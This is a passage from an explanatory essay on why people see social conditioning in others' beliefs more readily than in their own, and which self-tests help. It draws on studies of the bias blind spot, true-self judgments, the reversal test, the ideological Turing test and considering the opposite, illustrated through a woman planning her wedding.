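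But she should be less confident about the 4 than about how much she cares about the food. Morris and colleagues didn't test social choices, and they warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, what sways them in such choices. Latané and Darley's participants denied that other people had influenced them, and people generally think others conform more than they do themselves. Ana may well put the figure at 2. A small wedding would then seem to be worth at least 1 even if every relative disapproved, and she would conclude that their opinion could never lead her to choose a large one.

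To find out why approval matters to her, Ana would need more than introspection. Her brother grew up in the same house and may remember what happened when one of them disappointed their parents. An old diary might show that she wanted to elope at nineteen. Her mother could also tell her a good deal, but would probably say she had only wanted Ana to be happy, since she would be explaining her own behaviour as well as Ana's.

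## Why is conditioning easier to see in other people?

Inés thinks Ana's unmarried colleagues stay single only because it is the fashion in the city. When Ana repeats "poor man" at the office, her colleagues think Inés pities bachelors only because everyone in her village does. Both explanations could be right, but neither Inés nor the colleagues have asked where their own opinions came from.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a conclusion they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. Similarly, when people look for conditioning, they ask what reasons support a view they hold, but how anybody could have come to hold a view they reject. Most beliefs have both a social history and some reasons in their favour, so people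 usually find whichever they look for.

In the late 1990s Michael Shermer and Frank Sulloway asked Americans why they believed in God and why they thought other people did. The most common reason people gave for their own belief was the beauty or complexity of the world (29%), but only 6% thought this was why others believed. The most common reasons they gave for other people's belief were that it was comforting (26%) and that their parents had raised them to believe (22%). Each believer is one of the "other people" the rest were describing, so these answers can't all be right.

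People who look for conditioning mostly in opinions they reject can be misled even if they judge every opinion they examine correctly. Suppose that half of the opinions Ana holds and half of those she rejects are conditioned, and that she always recognises conditioning when she looks for it. If she examines 80% of the opinions she rejects and 10% of her own, she will find conditioning in 40% of the opinions she rejects and 5% of her own, so she will think her opponents are eight times as conditioned as she is.

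### The bias blind spot

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. They described several biases to students and asked how much the students and the average American showed each one. Plowman (2020) recounts in *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* that people thought they were less prone than others to biases such as the halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything else about a person seem better.

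Warning people about the bias did not help much. In another of the 2002 studies, most students rated themselves better than average on a mix of good and bad traits. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate the ratings had been. Sixty-three per cent said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

Some people who think they are less biased than average may be right. But being intelligent doesn't seem to be a good reason to think so. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did well on tests of thinking had blind spots about their own biases at least as large as everyone else's.

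### Looking at thoughts or at behaviour

Pronin argues that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts. Many biases leave no trace there, so people find none and conclude that they are unbiased. But they judge other people mainly by their behavior. *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007) tested whether the same habit of looking inward hides people's own conformity from them.

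In their first study, 44 Princeton students read about sixteen kinds of social influence, such as copying a companion's gestures or picking up moral values from Hollywood celebrities. They rated how much each one affected them on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant as much as it affected the average Princeton student. Their ratings averaged 3.69. The gap is small, but students as a group can't be less impressionable than the average student. Other people had judged how desirable each influence was and how likely someone would be to notice it. The students denied undesirable influences more than desirable ones, as you would expect from vanity, but they also denied unnoticed influences more than noticeable ones.

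The second study tried to remove vanity as a reason for people to deny being influenced. The researchers told half of a group of students who owned an iPod, then a fashionable music player, that buying one because friends have one is good, since it helps people connect. They told the other half that it is bad, since it makes people less individual. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant "the same as the average student", the first group rated the social influence on their own purchase at 3.50 and the second at 3.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But even the first group rated such influence as only slightly desirable, at 5.65 out of 9, so many may still have found it a little embarrassing.

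In the third study, 44 students voted on eighteen proposals about university life after learning whether a panel of Princeton undergraduates supported each one. The researchers had made up the panel's positions at random, so students who ignored it would have agreed with it about nine times. They agreed 10.55 times on average. Each student then saw their own voting record and one that supposedly belonged to another participant but was actually a scrambled version of their own, with the same number of agreements. Students rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 out of 7 and its influence on the other person at 3.61. They also remembered agreeing with the panel less often than the other person had.

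The two records gave them no reason to judge themselves differently, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about themselves. If a share *f* of the votes simply followed the panel and the rest agreed with it half the time, then

18*f* + 9(1 − *f*) = 10.55,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.17. The panel decided about three votes in eighteen, so a student who said that the content of the proposals had mattered much more was probably right. The mistake may have been to think that the other person had followed the panel more.

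The fourth study was designed to rule out one obvious explanation, that people know their own thoughts but have to guess at everyone else's. Stanford students read three political proposals, each with the supposed positions of the Democrats and Republicans, and wrote down all their thoughts before voting. Each had a partner who read those thoughts, saw the votes and judged how much the party had influenced the voter. On average, the voters sided with their own party on 2.38 of the three proposals.

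| Rating from 1 to 7 | Voters judging themselves | Partners judging the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the party | 3.97 | 4.84 |
| Influence of the voter's own thoughts and opinions | 5.78 | 5.50 |
| Attention the judge paid to the voter's thoughts | 5.50 | 5.03 |
| Attention the judge paid to how the votes matched the party's position | 4.09 | 5.06 |

Voters who had written down more thoughts about their party also rated its influence on them higher, with a correlation of 0.58. For the partners, the correlation was only 0.06, so they didn't treat the voters' thoughts as the best evidence, even though they had read them. The voters may have been partly right, though. Each proposal came with the parties' arguments, for example that larger cargo ships would bring jobs, and those arguments may have convinced some voters to agree with their party.

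In the last study, 92 students chose between two accounts of what it would mean to conform. In one scenario, most people at a restaurant table order the Caesar salad, and a person could conform either by considering the others' choice or by ordering the same salad. Students chose the account based on thoughts 63% of the time when the scenarios were about themselves, but 38% of the time when they were about other people. By that account, a person can order the same salad as everyone else without conforming, as long as she was thinking about the salad itself and not about what the others ordered.

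Plowman repeated the iPod study at Appalachian State University with 287 students and iPhones. She also tested a rival explanation, that people tend to rate any single item above the group it came from. In one experiment, people smelled six pleasant soaps and rated a randomly chosen one as nicer than the rest. They might likewise rate any individual as less of a conformist than a crowd. Plowman therefore asked half the students about a close friend. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant average, students rated the influence of friends and classmates at 3.56 for their own purchase and 4.01 for their friend's purchase. If the rival explanation were right, both ratings would be below 4.

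The effect was weaker than at Princeton, about 15% of the distance from the midpoint to the bottom of the scale instead of 42%. More than nine in ten of the students surveyed owned an iPhone, so buying one looked very much like conformity from the outside, yet the owners still thought their own purchase was a little more independent than most.

### When the party has already decided

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) is the best-known evidence that people follow their political group without noticing. Cohen showed each American student one of two invented welfare programmes. The generous one paid a family with one child about $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and help with housing. The harsh one paid $250 a month, offered no food stamps or housing, and ended permanently after eighteen months. When no party was mentioned, liberals preferred the generous programme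 and conservatives the harsh one. But when Cohen told students which party supported the programme, liberals favoured whatever the Democrats supported and conservatives favoured whatever the Republicans supported, with little regard to its content.

When asked what had swayed them, the students cited the details of the programme and their own principles. Pronin and colleagues note that the students denied their party had influenced them but recognised that it would influence the average Democrat or Republican.

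Later research suggests that parties strongly influence people's opinions but rarely cancel out other influences. John Bullock (2011) gave people fuller descriptions of policies and found that the content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) ran an experiment on 24 issues with 4,531 Americans. They told some participants that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with an argument they read. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the argument did, but the argument persuaded them about as much as it would have if they hadn't known the leader's position. In Denmark, Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard followed the same voters while parties reversed their positions on welfare benefits, and many of the parties' supporters quickly changed their minds too.

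Following a party can be a reasonable shortcut for someone who trusts it and has no time to read the bill. But the students were wrong about where their opinion came from. A liberal who thinks she supports a programme because it is generous has no reason to re-examine her support if the party adopts a harsh one, since she expects to notice the difference.

### "That isn't what you really want"

Besides disagreeing about what caused a person's choice, people disagree about which of that person's wants are really theirs. The observer's own values affect this second judgment.

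Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure" while constantly fighting his own desire for men. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told his story in the *New York Times* in 2011, and the Uehiro blog's *What is my “true self”?* discusses it. The common advice to look within and be true to himself doesn't settle which side Pierpont should take. Knobe reported that most members of the public thought the desire was the real Pierpont and his church had taught him the rest. Most philosophers have identified the self with what a person values on reflection, which would make the real Pierpont the preacher.

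Knobe suspected that people decide such cases by asking, without realising it, which side is good. He tested this with George Newman and Paul Bloom in a 2014 paper. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of its studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. Participants read about people who had changed, and rated how far each change had brought out the person's true self. Four of the changes were meant to please conservatives, such as an atheist becoming religious, and four to please liberals, such as a sexist coming to treat women as equals. The table gives the average ratings on a scale that ran up to 9.

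| Participants | Changes meant to please liberals | Changes meant to please conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of a person's true self in changes towards their own values, and this pattern was much stronger than in the original study. The result probably understates how differently the two sides judge some questions, because plenty of conservatives would also welcome some of the changes meant to please liberals, such as a greedy person becoming generous or someone giving up vandalising abortion clinics.

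The other study used changes that nearly everyone considers good or bad. Participants had to say whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self", which Lee and Feldman defined as things the person had learned from society or others. This is very close to asking whether the change was conditioned. About 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self when someone stopped being an alcoholic, but only 35% did when someone became one. The figures were 77% for giving up support for terrorism and 46% for taking it up. There were exceptions, such as the case of a boss, where more participants saw the true self in a change for the worse than in a change for the better.

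When participants could rate the two selves separately, they gave the surface self about 47 points out of 100 for both good and bad changes, and the true self 68 for good changes and 55 for bad ones. So people were more willing to attribute a change to the true self when they liked it, but they weren't especially keen to blame society for changes they disliked. When they had to choose one or the other, they chose society by default for changes they didn't attribute to the true self.

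Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms. People were slightly more inclined to see the true self in changes that followed the norms, though one might expect the opposite. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2 for the political changes.

Whether a person endorses her own desire seems to matter less than philosophers have supposed when people judge if it belongs to her true self. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people say that the craving isn't part of her true self. If that were because she rejects it, they should say the same when Sandra is disgusted by heroin but wishes she weren't, because all her friends take it. Yet people tend to say that her disgust does belong to her true self. Knobe reports a similar pattern when a student is torn between two university subjects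 and neither desire is better than the other. People tend to link her true self to the subject she can't help reading about at night, not the one she thinks she ought to study.

The same thing happens with the word "values". *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study in which participants read about Jim, who sometimes acts on feelings that he wishes he didn't have. If Jim believed in racial equality but felt a pull towards discrimination, participants tended to say that he didn't value discrimination. If he believed in discrimination but felt a pull towards equality, they tended to say that he did value equality, although he rejected that feeling just as firmly.

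Someone who says "That isn't what you really want" may therefore be expressing their own values more than describing the other person. If a colleague who finds big weddings wasteful tells Ana that she would really prefer a small one, Ana should ask what the colleague has noticed about her. Perhaps the colleague has seen her sigh whenever she opens the guest list. If the colleague can only say that nobody could really want to spend that much on a party, she is just giving her own opinion of big weddings. Inés would be doing the same if she told a niece who wanted a wedding with two witnesses and a lunch that she had only picked up the idea in the city.

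Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that people generally consider their own true selves good, as well as other people's, even in cultures as different as Russia, Singapore and Colombia. But Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true selves higher, at 83 out of 100, than the average person's, at 72. Ana's aunts may have taught her generosity as well as pity for bachelors, yet she may be tempted to conclude that whatever she is proud of is really her and whatever embarrasses her came from them.

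The Uehiro blog piece argues that the ordinary notion must be faulty if it can't allow that some people are racists deep down. On this view, Pierpont's desires and convictions would both define who he is, and the argument should be about which of them he ought to live by. That seems a better argument to have, since both sides can at least see that they disagree about values.

### Does explaining a belief weaken it?

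People who agree about what caused a belief may still disagree about whether the cause is a reason to doubt it. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments on this, reported in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*. In the first, participants read about Michael, who learns that a region of his brain was active when he stated one of his beliefs, such as that there is a God. They then rated how his confidence in the belief should change, from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

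Participants sensibly thought that Michael should become more confident, by 1.36 on average, if he read that activity in this region usually goes with true beliefs, and less confident, by 0.40, if he read that it usually goes with false ones. But they also thought he should become more confident, by 0.83, when he learned only that the region is active during religious beliefs, which is not evidence about God either way.

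People seem to find an explanation reassuring if the brain is working as it should. In the second experiment, participants read that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true, but they still thought Michael should gain confidence if the region was working "normally" (0.75) and not if it was working "abnormally" (−0.06). The result was the same in the third experiment, which used explanations that mentioned genes, habits of reasoning or a child's attachment to its parents. In the fourth, participants' answers depended on whether the brain was doing "what it evolved to do", not on whether the pattern of activity was common or rare. Yet evolution could have favoured a comforting belief over a true one.

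People's prior beliefs also affected their reactions. In the third experiment, participants expected to become more confident if science traced their own belief to a normal process or the opposite belief to an abnormal one. In the fifth, 230 believers and 231 atheists read about a supposed discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism. They answered questions such as whether they would accept it and whether somebody should replicate it first. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery linked atheism to "mini-seizures" or some other abnormality than to normal brain activity. When it explained belief in God, they were more sceptical of the normal explanation. Believers' answers leaned the same way, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

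None of the experiments mentioned religious families or relatives in a village, so they are only indirect evidence about why people call a belief conditioned. But they do suggest why people choose one description of an upbringing over another. "Her parents brought her up to value marriage" and "her parents conditioned her to value marriage" can describe the same childhood, but the first suggests that the upbringing worked properly and the second that something went wrong. People probably find the first more natural for values they share.

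### Explaining the mistake before finding one

The writer C. S. Lewis criticised this way of arguing in an essay from the 1940s and called it *Bulverism*, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly.

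His own example of the proper order was a man who says he has plenty of money in the bank and a friend who suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to go through the figures to find out, because studying the man's psychology won't tell him. It's worth asking why the man got the figures wrong only if they don't add up.

This is right when someone can check the figures. But a belief's source can be a reason for doubt before anyone has found a mistake, as with the weather forecast that came from a horoscope. So saying "you only think that because of how you grew up" is Bulverism if the speaker treats it as proof that the belief is false, but not if they mean that the belief needs checking.

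The charge that a belief is conditioned is much harder to answer if denying it counts as further proof. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud discussed a critic's complaint that psychoanalysts play "heads I win, tails you lose" because they treat a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as confirmation and rejection as resistance. Freud answered that neither a yes nor a no settles whether the interpretation is right, and that an analyst must wait to see what the patient says and does later.

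Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with counting both answers. Suppose that Ana's colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's wish for a large wedding is conditioned. She expects Ana to deny it 90% of the time if it is, and 80% of the time if it isn't. If Ana denies it, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

So a denial can be evidence of conditioning, though it is very weak evidence here. But if Ana admits to being conditioned, the chance that she is conditioned must fall, to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33%. This odd result shows how odd the assumption was. Anyone who thinks a denial supports the charge has to accept that a confession counts against it. If the colleague would become surer whatever Ana said, she should have been surer before she asked.

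### Testing a claim of false consciousness

Friedrich Engels wrote in an 1893 letter that ideology involves a "false consciousness", in which a thinker doesn't know his real motives. Marxists and others have since used the phrase for beliefs that lead people to accept their own disadvantage. Critics often object that nobody could refute a claim that someone has false consciousness, since that person would be expected to deny it.

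The objection is fair for some uses of the phrase, but the claim can be made testable. Whoever makes it must say which belief is false and give evidence against it. They must also name the cause that keeps people believing it, and say what those people would think or do without that cause. Researchers can then test the claim by changing the cause or finding a place where it has changed. Cohen changed which party was said to support a programme. In Riyadh, researchers corrected men's beliefs about what other men thought of working wives, and more of the men then helped their wives look for work. The result didn't depend on whether the men would admit to following a norm.

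In 2003 the psychologist John Jost and his colleagues proposed that people who do badly out of a social system are sometimes its keenest defenders, because they need to believe that their suffering is justified. They found this pattern in several American surveys. In 2013 Mark Brandt looked for it in much larger surveys, covering many countries and decades, and found little sign of it. His result counts against the idea that disadvantage generally leads people to defend the system, though some people may still defend a system that harms them.

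Ana's colleague could test her own claim by predicting what Ana will want if the aunts announce that they would love a small wedding. If Ana still wants two hundred guests, the colleague might answer that Ana has internalised the norm. She could be right, since people do keep following internalised norms without pressure from others. But then she needs another prediction, for instance that women whose families never cared about weddings seldom want large ones. Without one, nothing could show her claim about Ana to be false.

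### Dissent and independence

People who pride themselves on disagreeing with everyone can mistake their dissent for proof that they think for themselves. At nineteen, Ana wanted to elope, and she may have thought it was the first decision she had made without her family. But suppose her mother had called it a lovely idea and offered to drive her to the registry office. If Ana would then have lost interest, her wish depended on her parents as much as an obedient daughter's would. Parents' wishes predict a daughter's choices equally well whether she always follows them or always does the opposite.

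Dissent from one group is often agreement with another. When Asch gave his subjects a single ally who chose the correct line, they went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Ana now finds it easy to disagree with her aunts about bachelors, but everybody else in her office disagrees with them too. Her dissent shows that she isn't simply repeating what her aunts say, but not that she has looked at the evidence.

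The mathematician Jonathan Touboul has modelled how people who all want to be different can end up alike. If they take a while to notice what the majority is doing, many of them switch away from it at about the same time and in the same direction. In 2019 *MIT Technology Review* reported on his work and illustrated it with a photograph of a bearded young man in a woollen hat. A reader complained that the magazine had used his picture without permission, but the editors checked and found that the photograph was of someone else.

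## Which self-tests help to find conditioned beliefs?

Looking inward won't help people much to find the opinions they would keep whatever the evidence, because they see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Several writers have proposed tests to use instead. In most of them, a person imagines one thing changed, such as who else holds the belief, and notices whether their opinion changes too. Researchers have tried two methods on people. In one, participants pose as an opponent. In the other, they ask themselves what they would have thought of the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. The other tests seem to rest only on arguments and examples.

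### If nobody else thought so

The programmer and investor Paul Graham proposed one of the best-known tests in *What You Can't Say* (2004). He asks readers whether they have any opinions they would hesitate to voice among their peers. If they have none, he thinks they probably believe whatever they are told, because someone who considered every question independently would be unlikely to arrive at exactly the opinions now in favour, including the mistaken ones. Graham compares these shared mistakes to the small errors that mapmakers deliberately put in their maps to catch copyists. If another map has the same errors, its maker almost certainly didn't survey the land.

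The strength of this argument depends on how often an independent thinker would agree with her friends anyway. Suppose they have settled views on fifty unrelated questions. If an independent thinker would agree with each view 80% of the time, her chance of agreeing with all fifty is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. If she would agree 98% of the time, the chance is 36%. So complete agreement is unremarkable if her friends are nearly always right, or if she chose them because they think as she does. Shared errors would be better evidence of copying, but she would have to investigate the questions herself to recognise the errors.

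Having a forbidden opinion isn't much reassurance either, because Ana would have one at the office if she merely repeated what her aunts say about bachelors. Answering "no" may not worry some people. Graham later argued that the more conventional-minded people are, the safer they think it is for everyone to speak, because their own opinions are the accepted ones.

Graham also suggests ways to find beliefs to question. One is to look for ideas that people attack with labels such as "divisive" instead of saying they are false. Another is to look for ideas that are taboo in one's own society but were considered harmless in many other times and places. His example is a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that told staff not to compliment a colleague's clothes. By the same rule, the condemnation of slavery would count as a possible mistake, since a great many societies accepted slavery, so the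 comparison can suggest which beliefs to examine but can't show that they are wrong.

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the American writer Julia Galef describes a *conformity test* for a single view. A person imagines that the people who share the view tell her they have changed their minds, then asks herself whether she would still hold it and be comfortable defending it to them. Galef reports that Barack Obama did something similar with his advisers. When one of them agreed with him, he would pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to explain why the view was right. This is harder than the imaginary version because the adviser must give reasons.

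Ana can try the conformity test on her wish for a large wedding by imagining that her parents and aunts now find big weddings tiresome. This is the test for a conditional preference, done in her head. The guests are part of what she wants, so she has to imagine them still there but with no opinion of the wedding. She could picture two hundred guests who enjoy themselves but forget by morning whose wedding it was. If she still wants that party, she probably wants the dancing. If it seems pointless because nobody in the village will talk about it, she wanted the admiration at least as much as the dancing. She may be wrong about how she would feel, though, and a wish she has thoroughly internalised would survive the test.

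### Judging one's own creed as a stranger would

In *The Outsider Test for Faith* (2013), John Loftus, a former minister who became an atheist, asks believers to examine their own religion as outsiders, with the same scepticism they apply to other religions. He argues that people mostly adopt the religion around them and that, because religions contradict one another, one adopted in this way is likely to be false.

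The test can expose special treatment, such as accepting miracles in one's own scripture on evidence one would laugh at in another. But it requires believers to have a standard for judging other religions. A Christian may never have weighed the evidence for Hinduism, and may reject it only because it conflicts with Christianity. It would make no sense for her to apply that standard to her own faith. People who try the test also disagree about the result. David Marshall, a Christian writer, replied in *How Jesus Passes the Outsider Test* (2014) that Christianity passes, partly because so many outsiders have converted to it.

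Galef's *double-standard test* is more general. A person asks whether she is judging one person or group by a standard she wouldn't apply to another. Ana can use it on her belief about people who never marry. She writes down everything she remembers that seemed to support it, then changes the person's marital status:

| What Ana remembers | The same fact about a married man |
|---|---|
| The bachelor next door looked glum on Sundays | Her uncle looked glum on Sundays, and everyone said he was tired |
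| He ate alone most evenings | Her uncle ate with his wife most evenings, and they rarely spoke |
| He once said that he wished he had married | Her uncle once said that he wished he hadn't, and everyone laughed |

If she finds that she counted the left-hand column as evidence and ignored the right-hand one, her grounds for the belief are much weaker than she thought, but she still doesn't know whether it is false. The test can't detect standards that are equally low for everyone. People also sometimes have good reason to use different standards, such as when they ask for more evidence from a neighbour who reports seeing a ghost than from one who reports seeing a cat.

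### Moving the number the other way

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to find *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for an option because it is how things already are. The paper describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply preferred to keep it at its existing price, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58% preferred to keep it, and only 6% chose the reliable one. In another experiment, an investment became much more popular when people read that they already held it, and other researchers replicated this result.

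The reversal test applies to anything that can increase or decrease. If a person thinks an increase would make things worse, she asks whether a decrease would too. If so, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be the best one, because few points on a scale are better than the points on both sides of them. If she can't, she should suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence safely but wouldn't want to lower it either.

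Ana can apply the reversal test to her guest list. If 150 guests seem too few to her and 250 too many, she has to explain why 200 is better than either. Perhaps the hall holds 200, or she has counted the people she would miss. If the only explanation is that all her cousins had 200, she has learned where the number came from, but she may still want a crowd. The test is less informative about large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It isn't suspicious to think that 20 guests and 2,000 would both be worse than 200.

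People can have good reasons to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord discuss four:

- evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body;
- changing may cost too much, as it might for the United States to adopt the metric system;
- the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains;
- the change may benefit only people who would not otherwise exist.

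Ana might have paid a deposit on the hall, which is an ordinary example of the second.

To take account of such reasons, Bostrom and Ord add the *Double Reversal Test*. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly offset the damage. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would suggest poisoning the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that, if so, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

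Similarly, if a rail strike kept forty relatives away, Ana might invite forty colleagues to fill the hall. If the strike then ended, she might be happy to fit in all 240 guests and wonder why she had ever objected to that number. Or she might keep the colleagues on the list only because withdrawing an invitation is rude. That reason didn't exist until she invited them, so keeping them wouldn't show that she should have planned for 240. The double test works only if the first change creates no new obligations, which is more likely with water supplies than with guest lists.

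Bostrom and Ord cite experiments that reveal the bias, but none in which people used either test to get rid of it.

### Passing for an opponent

In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed a way to test this claim in a post on Econlib (2011). In his *ideological Turing test*, a person tries to pass for an ideological opponent, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in Alan Turing's test. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

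Caplan thought that being able to state opposing views as well as the people who hold them was a sign of objectivity and wisdom. He also concluded, more boldly, that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still disagree with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt in which a libertarian blogger wrote liberal arguments that more readers found unconvincing than convincing. But his readers knew he was a libertarian, which a proper Turing test would have hidden from them.

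In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a fairer version in Britain. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own position on veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit, and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated these reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed the strict test if people who really held the position agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they rated it at least as highly as the average reason from their own side, rounded to the nearest point on a seven-point scale.

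| People posing as their opponents | Pass rate, strict test | Pass rate, relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | 44% | 66% |

Vegans did badly on the strict test because non-vegans weren't very impressed by anyone's reasons for eating meat. They rated even their own side's reasons 4.49 on average, which rounds down to "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass the relative test with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. The researchers also removed insults before raters saw the reasons. One person had written that opponents of the vaccine were idiots who feared becoming magnetic, and the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". Someone who wrote such insults would probably have done worse in Caplan's chat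 room.

People who passed tended to think better of their opponents. But those who spent more time researching the topic, or discussing it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass.

Americans did even better in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In at least 100 words each, 902 people explained why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were lying. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes, with a bonus for accuracy, but did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans were as convincing as moderates. A statistical model correctly classified about 70% of the statements, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed.

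If even strong partisans can pass, passing shows little about whether a belief is conditioned. Ernest, the minister who preached against votes for women, could probably have summarised the feminist book his aunt once gave him without doubting his own view. Failing is more informative, since someone who can't give a single reason for her opponents' view that they would accept has probably never considered their case. But Ana can't mark her own attempt. The writers' predictions of how many readers they would fool were unrelated to how many they fooled.

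Arguing the other side might also change how people feel about it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into a game for this purpose in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. The 203 participants defended their own side or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing. But people can become less hostile towards their opponents and still hold a belief that no evidence would change.

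### Considering the opposite

The most direct test for a conditioned belief is to imagine different evidence. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. In earlier research, readers had thought the study that supported their view was better done, and said they were surer of that view after reading both.

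Lord and his colleagues told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this made no real difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. These participants no longer favoured the study they agreed with, and no longer reported that their views had become more extreme. People told to be fair usually think they already are, whereas the second instruction gives them something specific to do.

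However, Arthur Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that people in such experiments often say their opinions have become more extreme when their before-and-after ratings show no such change. So considering the opposite may have corrected what people said about their attitudes more than the attitudes themselves. The evidence that people judge studies unevenly doesn't depend on these reports of change.

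Later experiments extended the method to other tasks. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a high or a low price. The suggestion swayed the experts less if they had first considered reasons it might be wrong. But the method can backfire if people try to think of too many alternatives. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently became surer that the real outcome had been inevitable. They found it hard to think of ten and apparently concluded that there weren't many. Two or three good reasons are probably enough.

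Ana can use the method on her belief when she reads that unmarried people in their seventies say they are about as happy as married ones. Her first thought is that the unmarried people are pretending. She then asks whether she would have suspected anyone of pretending if the unmarried people had said they were miserable. If not, she should either drop the objection or apply it to the married people too. If she instead objects that the study covered only people healthy enough to answer a questionnaire, she can keep the objection, because she would have raised it against the opposite result too.

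Training can reduce confirmation bias, at least for a while. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with an educational game reduced several biases, including this one, by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months later. A video had smaller effects. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge had 290 graduate students play such a game before or after solving a business case, without telling them the two were connected. Those who played first were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. But a 2021 review by Johan Korteling and colleagues found only twelve adequate studies of whether the effects of such training last or carry over to other tasks. None of this shows that an hour's training would loosen a belief held since childhood.

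### When giving reasons does nothing, or does harm

The most obvious self-test is to write down why one holds a belief. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau tested this on about 3,000 British voters in 2022. Half of them, chosen at random, had to think carefully and give as many reasons as they could for their views on issues such as the minimum wage before choosing a position, while the rest just chose. The typical person who gave reasons spent 69 seconds on each issue before choosing, compared with six seconds for the others.

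The extra minute had almost no effect. On average, the positions of people who gave reasons were no further to the left or right than other people's, and no closer to one another. About four months later, their positions had shifted as much as everyone else's. Their views on different issues were slightly more consistent with one another in the first sample, but not in a second sample of 1,438 people.

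Blumenau thinks this fits the idea that people form political opinions the way Haidt says they form moral verdicts, with quick feelings first and reasons afterwards. But people may have already had the same few reasons in mind and just written them down. The answers were typically only 15 to 22 words long, and nobody had to consider the other side. A longer examination might do more, but it seems that listing reasons for a belief usually leaves it unchanged.

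Giving reasons may even make people worse at judging what they want. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the students who gave reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if that has little to do with how much they enjoy the jam.

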